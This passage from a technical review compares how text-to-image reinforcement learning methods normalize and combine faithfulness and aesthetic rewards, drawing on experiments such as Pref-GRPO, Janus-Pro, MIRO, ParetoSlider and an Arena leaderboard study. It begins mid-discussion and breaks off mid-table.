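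The large gap on FLUX depends on an unusually weak baseline. In *DanceGRPO* itself, FLUX reached 0.687 with the same two rewards and the same division, so the division alone cannot explain the fall to 0.54. The SLAS experiments used public prompts instead of DanceGRPO's curated set, which could have made reward hacking more likely.

The two methods may also combine the rewards differently. DanceGRPO adds z-scores, so a ratio of 0.7:1.4 gives CLIPScore twice the effective weight of HPSv2.1. The SLAS paper says both methods used the same reward configuration, but its formulas contain only one reward, so they don't show how SLAS combines two. If SLAS adds the raw scores first, the effective weights again depend on the scores' spreads, and the comparison changes those weights as well as the division by the standard deviation.

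If SLAS instead applies the power to each score before adding, it favours images that excel on one score. Suppose one image leads by 2 on HPSv2.1 and by 0 on CLIPScore, while another leads by 1 on both, in standardized units. A plain sum gives both images 2, but with $\gamma = 1$ the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. The paper does not test the power and the batch scaling separately, so the results support the method as a whole and not any one part.

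### Training on win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues also blame dividing by the standard deviation for reward hacking. Their Pref-GRPO experiments trained FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images. With HPSv2 as the reward, image quality began to collapse at around step 160, and the images became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, another preference scorer, the images shifted more gradually toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together within groups, which fits their explanation, but the two scorers differ in many other ways.

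As a remedy, they train on win rates from a pairwise model. A control version calculates the win rates from UnifiedReward's scores instead, so the scorer stays the same and only the form of the reward changes. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, measures prompt faithfulness in much the same way as UniGenBench++.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
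| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 plus CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |
| The same, plus CLIP | 70.02 | 71.26 | 22.86 | 1.41 | 6.44 |

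Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gained over those scores on UniGenBench, or 12%, and for 26% of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the pairwise model. Wang, Li and colleagues nonetheless consider relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because the control version already reduced the drift toward dark images. Their evidence for this reduction is example images, and the benchmark scores suggest that a better judge mattered more than relative comparison.

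Tiny score gaps still produce an illusory advantage with win rates. In a group of eight without ties, the standard deviation of the win rates is always 0.327, so the best image always gets an advantage of 1.53. A z-score of the raw scores can reach 2.65 in a group of that size if one image is far ahead of the rest. Win rates limit such outliers, which may explain the small gain in the control version.

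The fixed spread of win rates matters when a developer adds another reward. If a CLIP cosine with a standard deviation of 0.01 were added to win rates without weighting or normalization, it would contribute only about 0.1% of the sum's variance. In the experiment, adding CLIP raised scores on both faithfulness benchmarks and lowered PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. If CLIP caused these changes, Wang, Li and colleagues probably gave it a large weight or normalized it separately.

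The pairwise model also makes training slower. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing are separate choices

An experiment by Deng and colleagues seems to support normalizing rewards within each prompt. They trained with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, and used HPSv2 as the reward. DDPO normalizes rewards for each prompt separately once that prompt has appeared often enough. With about 100,000 prompts and 512 per epoch, each prompt appeared only about five times in 1,000 epochs. DDPO therefore mostly used an average over all the prompts in an epoch, and training failed.

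To check the cause, they ran a small experiment with 45 animal prompts, training DDPO with and without normalization within each prompt. Training was stable only with the normalization.

This test replaced both the prompt's mean and its standard deviation with shared values, and the change of mean is the more likely cause of the instability. Suppose the images for an easy prompt average 0.30 on HPSv2 and those for a hard prompt average 0.24, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The overall mean is 0.27, so training reinforces almost every image for the easy prompt, including poor ones, and discourages almost every image for the hard prompt, including good ones. A shared standard deviation cannot cause this, because dividing by it never changes an advantage's sign.

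Results from PRDP, the method Deng and colleagues propose, support this explanation. Its pairwise comparisons cancel each prompt's average without dividing by a standard deviation, and training stayed stable on the same 100,000 prompts. However, PRDP uses a different loss from DDPO and also needed a limit on the size of each update to remain stable.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Training benefits from comparing each image with others for the same prompt, but it does not always need to divide by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Removing the division can still cause problems when training uses several rewards. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model, trained without it, never learned the required format, although its accuracy barely fell.

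Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that standard GRPO gives the format reward its full effect in groups where only format varies. Without division by the standard deviation, the format reward's effect depends on its raw size, which may be too small to matter beside the correctness reward.

The same effect could be harmful when the smaller reward is a secondary goal. He and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of OCR (0.8), aesthetics (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1), and OCR improved much more slowly than when it was the only reward. They attribute this to conflict between the rewards. If the run kept GRPO's division, the model would also have trained at full strength on the other two rewards whenever all the OCR scores in a group were identical.

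### When one scorer barely separates the images

Suppose a developer gives HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore equal weights. For most prompts, their standard deviations across the group of images are 0.012 and 0.010, but for one prompt CLIPScore's is only 0.001. If the two scores are uncorrelated, converting them to z-scores within each group makes CLIPScore contribute half the variance of the sum for that prompt, even if the differences in its scores are mostly noise.

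A better choice for this case is to subtract each prompt's mean and divide each score by its typical spread within prompts, calculated over the batch. CLIPScore then accounts for about 1% of the variance for the unusual prompt and still about half for the others. The typical spread should exclude differences between prompts because, with spreads like those Lin and colleagues measured, including them would cut CLIPScore's effective weight to about a quarter. None of these image experiments compares the two divisors on a weighted sum with everything else unchanged, so the argument for this choice is mainly arithmetic.

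Other methods adjust the weights or the number of images. *DVAO*, a method for language models, changes each reward's weight according to its variance within the group. *SuperFlow* (2025) generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary more, so it uses less computation on groups whose images get similar rewards.

Scaling over the batch does not help when a scorer barely separates the images for any prompt. Its typical spread is then also tiny, so dividing by it enlarges the score differences for every prompt. This is appropriate if the scorer ranks images well and merely uses small units, as PickScore does without its factor $T$. If its ranking is close to random, the division enlarges noise. A developer cannot use the spread to tell these cases apart, but can check the scorer against human choices between images from the same generator and prompt, and reduce its weight if the two agree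 little more often than chance.

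## Experiments on prompt faithfulness against aesthetics

Normalization lets a developer control how much a faithfulness score and an aesthetic score each influence the combined reward, but it doesn't show how much of one quality a model must give up to gain the other. Some experiments measure this trade-off by training the same model on different rewards, and others by changing the balance between the two qualities within a single trained model.

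### Opposite drifts in Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that both interprets and generates images, in four separate runs with different rewards. One run used HPSv2, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt. A third used ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. Training covered about 3,000 steps, although the run with HPSv2 alone began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

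When HPSv2 was the reward, the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores rose, while the detector and ORM scores fell. The images had vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours, but their objects were less accurate. When the detector or ORM was the reward, the detector and ORM scores rose, while HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell. These models made simple scenes with the objects in the centre, where a detector finds them easily. Neither PickScore nor UnifiedReward rose consistently in any run.

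The drifts look less symmetrical on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts often require world knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table also includes a seven-billion-parameter version of the model and T2I-R1, an existing method that adds ORM and a question-answering model to HPSv2 and the detector.

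| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPSv2 | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Detector | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.5060 | 0.4420 | 0.5800 | 0.5975 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
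| T2I-R1 | 0.3370 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 | 0.4655 | 0.5925 | 0.6730 |

In the small model, every reward improved all three ratings. HPSv2 raised consistency slightly more than the detector did, although the detector's score fell during the HPSv2 run. A weak model apparently has so much room to improve that almost any sensible reward helps it. The trade-off appears in the larger model, where HPSv2 alone raised aesthetics by 0.10 but lowered consistency by 0.018 and realism by 0.073. In *DanceGRPO*, HPSv2.1 alone similarly raised GenEval for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered it for FLUX.

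Combining the two rewards gave better results than a compromise between them would. In the small model, the mix had higher consistency than either reward alone (0.3185, against 0.2960 and 0.2905) and kept 93% of HPSv2's aesthetic gain. In the larger model, it beat both single rewards on all three ratings. This is probably because each reward penalizes images that exploit the other. An over-saturated picture that has lost an object gets a low detector score, and a bare, centred object gets a low HPSv2 score. These are single runs rated by a language model, so a lead of 0.02 is weak evidence, but the results on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, are similar. There, the mix came within 0.003 of the detector reward alone on matching the prompt at both model sizes, and it beat both single rewards on perceived quality.

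The mix still produced images that looked over-saturated, and Hong and colleagues say training remained biased toward HPSv2. That bias is surprising if they added raw scores, because a detector's scores can differ by several tenths while HPSv2 cosines usually differ by hundredths. Ties in the detector's scores may explain it, because HPSv2's weight cancels whenever every image in a group is tied. In a test on image pairs, described below, the detector gave both images the same score 71% of the time.

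### Defects that the rewards miss

Under all four rewards, Janus-Pro also produced structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. The table gives Hong and colleagues' full results for the 202 pairs of clean and defective images mentioned earlier. A tie counts as half right in the accuracy figures.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
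|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

No choice of weights makes a sum of HPSv2 and the detector very accurate here. If the detector's weight is so large that HPSv2 only breaks ties, and HPSv2 is as accurate on the tied pairs as on the rest, the sum ranks about 61% of the pairs correctly. ImageReward and UnifiedReward do noticeably better than chance, so a sum that included them might reduce the defects somewhat, but none of the training runs used either one.

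Hong and colleagues instead built ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can process images, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They improved the question given to the model without changing the model's parameters. Using about 200 labelled images, a program collected those the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted human labels. The final question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and instructs the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 test pairs overlap with the images used for this tuning, the accuracy of 0.80 overstates how well the method works on new images.

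Adding ArtifactReward to each of the five rewards raised WISE's realism rating in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19, and raised consistency in nine. Aesthetics fell by 0.05 to 0.09 wherever HPSv2 was among the rewards. Without HPSv2, the change ranged from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.07. Hong and colleagues attribute the losses to less exaggerated colour, which would mean that some of the over-saturation had raised GPT-4o's aesthetics ratings. But adding a reward also reduces HPSv2's share of the total, which may account for some of the loss.

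### The price of a higher aesthetic target

*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off most directly. The researchers trained a small image generator from scratch on 16 million images, giving it seven scores for each image as inputs alongside the caption. The scores came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, a CLIP variant, VQAScore and a scorer for scientific accuracy. The model learned what images look like at every level of each score, so a user can request any combination of levels when generating an image.

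MIRO handles the scorers' different units by sorting each scorer's scores into bins that hold equal numbers of training images. This is rank normalization over a dataset rather than within a group, so a target of 1 means the top bin for every scorer. The generator also uses guidance, which pushes each image away from the prediction for low scores and toward the prediction for high ones.

The table gives GenEval scores for prompt faithfulness, and aesthetic and ImageReward scores measured on a separate set of prompts. Some models were trained only on real captions, and others on an equal mix of real captions and captions written by a language model.

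| Captions | Scores used as inputs | Choice at generation | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | none | – | 0.52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Real | aesthetic only | highest target | 0.33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| Real | HPSv2 only | highest target | 0.56 | 5.47 | 0.90 |
| Real | all seven | highest targets | 0.57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| Mixed | none | – | 0.57 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| Mixed | all seven | highest targets | 0.68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
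| Mixed | all seven | aesthetic target 0.625 | 0.75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |
| Mixed | all seven | best of 128 by aesthetic score | 0.63 | 6.81 | 1.04 |
| Mixed | all seven | best of 128 by ImageReward | 0.75 | 6.28 | 1.61 |

In this small generator, each aesthetic point gained lowered the GenEval score by roughly 0.07 to 0.13. Using the aesthetic score alone raised aesthetics by 1.47 points and lowered GenEval by 0.19, or 0.13 per point. In the model with all seven scores, raising the aesthetic target from 0.625 to 1 lowered GenEval by 0.07 per point, and picking the most aesthetic of 128 images lowered it by 0.09 per point.

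The trade-off appears only near the limit of what the model can do. With all seven scores as inputs and mixed captions, GenEval rose by 0.11 and the aesthetic score by 1.32 over the model without them. GenEval peaked at an aesthetic target of 0.625, so there is also no reason to ask for very plain images. Choosing the best of 128 images by ImageReward raised GenEval to 0.75 without lowering the average aesthetic score, though it took 128 times the computation. The model can evidently make images that are both faithful and attractive, but it doesn't do so reliably on the first attempt.

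Reward hacking of the kind seen in reinforcement learning can't explain the whole trade-off, because MIRO learns by imitating existing images rather than by searching for whatever raises a score. Its training data probably explain some of it. The web images with the highest aesthetic scores presumably include many landscapes and portraits but few pictures of exactly four clocks. A model conditioned on the top aesthetic bin would then lean toward the subjects and layouts common there, regardless of the prompt. GenEval may also contribute to the measured trade-off, since it relies on an object detector that may be less accurate on images with soft focus or a painterly style.

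### Fronts from merged models

MIRO has to learn from the scores during pretraining. An older method traces a front by merging models that already exist. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned one copy of a model for each reward and then merged the copies, much as Clark and colleagues mixed adapters. The merged parameters are $\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$, for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. This takes only two training runs, whereas a weighted sum of rewards needs a new run for every balance. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks would normally produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Their working hypothesis is that for every reward $R_k$,

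$$R_k(\theta(\lambda)) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_1) + \lambda\,R_k(\theta_2).$$

A merged model should therefore score at least as high on each reward as the average of the two original models' scores, weighted as in the merge. On a plot of the two rewards, the curve of merged models then lies on or above the straight line between the originals.

For images, "Rewarded soups" used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic predictors, ava, trained on the AVA photographs, and cafe, trained on a mix of real-life and manga images. For each predictor, the lower-scoring half of 10,000 generated images was dropped and a copy of the model was fine-tuned on the rest. Merging the two copies in different proportions produced a front that bulged outward, as predicted, and lay above the results of training on mixed rewards. The copy tuned for ava also improved on cafe, but the copy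 tuned for cafe did poorly on ava. Even so, merged models with a 10% or 20% share of the cafe copy beat the pure ava copy on both scores.

Merging had no such advantage over mixed rewards in most of their other experiments. The fronts were nearly the same in two summarization tasks and one image-captioning task, and an equal mix of rewards did slightly better on a simulated walking task. The image result also concerns two kinds of aesthetics, so it doesn't measure the trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics. The experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring it, because their scorers covered both qualities. Their merged models had similar faithfulness to models trained on a sum of rewards, and better aesthetics.

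### ParetoSlider

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, trained a single model that takes the reward weights as an input, so a user can move a slider between two goals when generating images. For each prompt, training draws random weights $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_M$ that add up to 1, sometimes with all the weight on one reward, and the model generates a group of images with those weights as input. Each reward has its own z-scores $A_m$ and its own DiffusionNFT loss $\mathcal L_m$, and training minimizes $\sum_m \omega_m \mathcal L_m$.

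ParetoSlider keeps the rewards separate until the losses are added, which it calls late scalarization. Here this is equivalent to a weighted sum of z-scores, because DiffusionNFT's loss is linear in the advantage up to a clipping limit, a property MARBLE also uses. The limit is 5, which no z-score can reach with 24 images per prompt, so clipping never occurs. ParetoSlider therefore normalizes each reward separately and combines them using weights that vary from prompt to prompt and are given to the model as input.

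One experiment changed only how the rewards were combined. Adding the raw rewards before normalizing gave a front of about the same extent, but the points were less evenly spaced, and intermediate weights tended to collapse toward photorealism. This is expected, because a mismatch in scale changes only the effective weights, which moves the model along the front without changing the front itself. The mismatch therefore matters little if every setting of the slider can be tried, but a single model trained with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 may end up with a very unequal balance.

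They measured each front by its hypervolume, the area covering every pair of scores that at least one of the method's points matches or beats. Each score is scaled so that 0 is the worst result of any method and 1 is the best. Five evenly spaced points on a straight line between the two extremes would have a hypervolume of 0.375, and a single point with the best result on both scores would have 1. The first task trades off photorealism against a sketch style in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The second is image editing, where following the instruction competes with preserving the original image.

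| Method | Photorealism and sketch | Instruction and preservation |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.827 | 0.459 |
| Varying the text guidance | – | 0.561 |
| Flow-Multi (one model, Pareto selection) | 0.683 | – |
| Five models with fixed weights | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Varying the image guidance | – | 0.395 |

In the first task, only two of the five fixed-weight models were on their own front, because training tended to collapse toward the dominant reward. A linear sum does this when the best compromise lies below the line between the extremes. Scale may also have contributed, since the fixed sums combined the rewards before normalization. But the slider model trained on raw sums covered the front well, so scale alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps a network that has to produce both extremes also learns to produce what lies between them.

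In editing, the advantage over fixed weights was much smaller, and varying the text guidance, which needs no training, came within 0.013 of ParetoSlider. Rewriting the prompt did almost as well in the first task, where the prompt can easily ask for a sketch. Neither front plots faithfulness against aesthetics. Editing comes closer, because following the instruction is a form of faithfulness, but its other objective is to preserve the source image rather than to make an attractive one.

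### Do the scorers penalize detail?

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claims that scorers give attractive images lower scores for being detailed. If they do, or if they give faithful images lower scores for being attractive, part of the measured conflict between faithfulness and aesthetics comes from the scorers. The paper also introduced the ICT and HP scores that Ba, Zhang and colleagues used in their later work on optimal transport.

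They divide the information in an image $v$ into a part shared with the prompt $t$ and a part the prompt doesn't mention, such as texture, atmosphere and background: $I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)$. They then approximate the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain image contains 6, of which 3 are shared with the prompt. The plain image scores 0.61. A richer image with 12.2 units, 3.2 of them shared, matches slightly more of the prompt but scores only 0.46. In general, the score falls whenever the shared information grows by a smaller factor than the square root of the image's total information. The formula is an analogy, however, because CLIP computes the angle between two learned embeddings and doesn't measure information.

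To test the idea, they had a language model enrich 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and generated new images from the enriched versions. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo used enriched prompts instead of the originals, its aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78, while the CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01. The lower scores may result from the generator neglecting part of the original request when the prompt is enriched, rather than from a bias. Promptist's relevance term was designed to limit this loss.

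Ba and colleagues also checked how often each scorer rated the enriched image above one that a person had chosen earlier for the same prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran nearly the reverse test. They rewrote 300 captions to ask for qualities that most people consider flaws, such as blur, poor lighting or sadness. They then made one image from each new prompt and a more conventional one from the original caption, and checked which image each scorer rated higher for the new prompt. They used a language model's judgments as the correct answers, and these agreed closely with people's.

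| Scorer | Prefers the enriched image (Ba and colleagues) | Prefers the requested unattractive image (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 91.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 85.1% |
| HPSv2 (left), HPSv2.1 (right) | 71.6% | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | – | 38.1% |

CLIP showed almost no preference between enriched and ordinary images. That is a weakness if the enriched ones are better, but it isn't the strong penalty that the theory suggests. PickScore and HPSv2 preferred the enriched image more than 70% of the time, although Ba and colleagues argue that preference scorers inherit CLIP's flaw. The larger problem with HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 is that they often favour a polished image over the plain or ugly one that the user asked for. CLIP's 91.3% on this second test may overstate its ability, since a bias towards plain images would also raise that score. PickScore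 does fairly well on both tests, so a scorer can pass one without failing the other.

A more controlled experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this. They edited only the expression in pictures of happy people. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP, which has no preference training. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) compared seven scorers on edited faces and found a bias toward attractive faces that seems to come from preference training rather than from CLIP. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its instructions to annotators emphasized personal taste the least.

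### Training on ICT and HP

To fix this, Ba and colleagues stopped rewarding a closer match once an image shows everything in the prompt. Their ICT (image-contained-text) reward is a CLIP model fine-tuned on new labels. The label for an ordinary image is its CLIP score divided by a threshold, capped at 1, and the label for any image from an enriched prompt is 1. Their HP (high preference) reward doesn't use the prompt. It is trained to rank the image from the enriched prompt above the one people chose, and that one above the one they rejected. A third reward, ICT-HP, multiplies the two scores. Unlike with a sum, rescaling one score doesn't change how the product ranks images, and a high HP score can't make up for an ICT score near zero.

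ICT and HP both scored the enriched image highest 100% of the time, but this is partly circular because their labels define that image as the best. They matched the original human choices about 65% of the time, no better than CLIP and ten percentage points below PickScore.

Training results are better evidence. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning by backpropagation. The last column gives how often ten annotators preferred the trained model's images to the original model's on 300 prompts. They considered both how well the images expressed the prompt and how visually appealing they were.

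| Reward | GenEval | Aesthetic score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 6.56 | – |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 6.57 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.69 | 6.59 | – |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 6.92 | – |
| ICT | 0.71 | 6.56 | 56.2% |
| ICT-HP | 0.70 | 6.56 | 67.3% |
| HP | – | 6.67 | 70.9% |

Ba and colleagues predicted that existing scorers would push a strong generator toward sparse, less attractive images. Training on CLIP alone did ruin the model, lowering GenEval to 0.13, but none of the three preference scorers lowered the aesthetic score. PickScore raised it most and lowered GenEval by 0.03, or 0.08 per aesthetic point, which is within the range measured for MIRO. Annotators still preferred the ICT-HP model to the PickScore model 71.4% of the time, so a higher aesthetic score didn't mean more appealing images. ICT-HP improved on the original model without a measurable loss on GenEval,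 which suggests that a better scorer can avoid some of the trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics.

Bias toward detail or plainness can't explain the whole trade-off. The detector that Hong and colleagues used doesn't compare embeddings as CLIP does, yet it also drove Janus-Pro toward bare, centred objects, because a picture needs nothing else to score well with a detector. Some prompts also describe images that most people find unattractive, so no scorer could fully reward both faithfulness and aesthetics for them.

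Balancing the scorers doesn't settle such cases either. Guo and colleagues tested the FLUX model from *DanceGRPO*, which was trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, normalized separately and weighted equally. About 64% of the time, its image for a prompt requesting unattractive qualities matched that prompt no better than its image for the ordinary caption did. From the original FLUX to the trained model, BLIP's rating of how well a face showed the requested emotion fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger and rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness. CLIPScore had half the weight, and CLIP usually identifies the right image in such cases. The training may still have failed because few of its prompts asked for anything unattractive, so the two scorers rarely disagreed about it.

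## Human votes on a model trained with normalized, equally weighted rewards

Language models or small groups of raters judged most of the training runs described so far. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard for image generators, can collect votes on a larger scale. Visitors to its website see two images without knowing which models made them, and choose the one they prefer. Ban and colleagues, all affiliated with Arena, trained two strong open-weights generators, FLUX.2-dev (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram-4 (9.3 billion), on a sum of separately normalized rewards, with every weight set to 1. They then entered the trained models in the leaderboard.

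### Three rewards with equal weights

The preference scorer is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that can process images. Ban and colleagues trained it on about 5 million Arena votes, cast from April 2025 to June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They also repeated most experiments with PickScore instead.

The faithfulness checklist comes from *Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team. Before training, a language model splits each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average, and records which questions depend on others. For "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", the question of whether the cat is red depends on whether there is a cat. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions about each image. A question fails automatically if a question it depends on has failed, and the reward is the share of questions answered "yes". In *Arena-T2I Hard*,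 a model trained with these dependencies beat one trained without them 54.2% of the time.

A model trained only for preference and faithfulness tends to add objects that make the requested ones easier to recognize. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint checklist discourages this with questions such as whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects not in the prompt.

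Applying the constraint checklist to every prompt turned harmless background detail into flat white. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward counts only for strict prompts, which make up 3,140 of the 10,000 used in training. For example, a request for a spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 400 other prompts and found that the language model labelled 20 of the 278 non-strict prompts as strict and missed 22 of the 122 strict ones.

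The rewards combine as follows, where $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other:

$$z_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(r_k) + \epsilon}, \qquad R_i = z_{\text{pref},i} + z_{\text{faith},i} + g\,z_{\text{constr},i}.$$

A batch contains 24 images for each of 48 prompts. This formula normalizes the rewards over the whole batch, while GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, and *Arena-T2I Hard* normalize them within each prompt's group. DiffusionNFT, the training algorithm, then compares each total $R_i$ with the mean for its prompt.

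Each reward's effective weight is therefore its spread within a prompt's group divided by its spread over the batch. This ratio can differ between rewards. Suppose differences between images of the same prompt supply half the variance of the preference scores but only a quarter of the variance of the checklist scores, because some prompts are much harder than others. The effective weights are the square roots of these fractions, 0.71 and 0.50, so the preference scores have 1.4 times the influence of the checklist scores. The actual balance is unknown because the study doesn't report these spreads.

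### Win rates over FLUX.2-dev

To compare the reward combinations, Ban and colleagues generated images for 1,000 user prompts not used in training. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, compared each trained model's image with one from the original FLUX.2-dev and chose the better one. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and GPT-5.4 repeated the evaluation. In the table, 0.5 means the trained model did as well as the original. Two runs use neither version of the preference term, so each has one result per judge.

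| Training | Gemini, Arena scorer | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena scorer | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's staged recipe | 0.290 | same run | 0.396 | same run |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | same run | 0.367 | same run |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| The same, plus gated constraints | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
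| The same, plus detectors | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two models | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards improved on either reward alone in all four columns. The gain over preference alone was 2.0 to 14.0 percentage points. Training on preference alone made the images less faithful to the prompt than the original model's, and increasingly so as training went on. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and sometimes dropped the requested style.

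The benefit of gated constraints is less consistent. Under Gemini, they added 5.3 points with the Arena scorer but only 0.4 with PickScore. Under GPT-5.4, they added 0.4 points with the Arena scorer and 7.4 with PickScore. The study's text gives the Gemini gains as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which doesn't match its table. The two-reward baseline is a reimplementation of the recipe from *Arena-T2I Hard*. If it kept that recipe's normalization within each prompt, it differs from the gated version in normalization as well as constraints.

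On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the gain from constraints almost disappeared. The two-reward model had a win rate of 0.556 and the model with gated constraints 0.563, while the averaged model still had the highest, at 0.601. Ban and colleagues suggest that constraints help less here because the prompts are simpler.

The public benchmark is also a fairer test because the researchers used the original 1,000 prompts to choose which version of each model to report. They saved each run at five points in training and kept the version with the highest win rate. The 95% confidence intervals for these win rates extend about 2.5 points either way. If the five versions were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the highest would inflate the result by about 1.5 points. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because all five were tested on the same prompts and against the same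 images from the original model. The researchers selected the baselines the same way, so the inflation affects absolute win rates more than comparisons between methods.

Each training recipe used only one random seed. The confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence even where the intervals are narrow.

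The quality of the preference scorer mattered about as much as the way the rewards were combined. With an Arena scorer trained on 10,000 votes, the recipe with gated constraints reached a win rate of 0.537 under Gemini. The win rate rose to 0.607 with 100,000 votes, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. PickScore gave 0.581 in the same recipe, so it was a better reward than the Arena scorer trained on 10,000 votes.

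### Gates, vetoes and model averaging

Ban and colleagues found two recurring forms of reward hacking among the first model's failures. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it made images look photographic when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses only the generated image, while the style detector compares that image with one from the original model. They use a language model to determine in advance which detectors apply to each prompt, because a photographic look isn't a failure when the prompt asks for a photograph.

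The detectors act as a veto. If one finds a problem in an image, it sets a positive preference z-score to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. An image that passes gets no bonus. The alternative is to add passing the detectors to the sum as another reward with a weight of 1. The table compares these choices and three others.

| Choice | Gemini, Arena scorer | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena scorer | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
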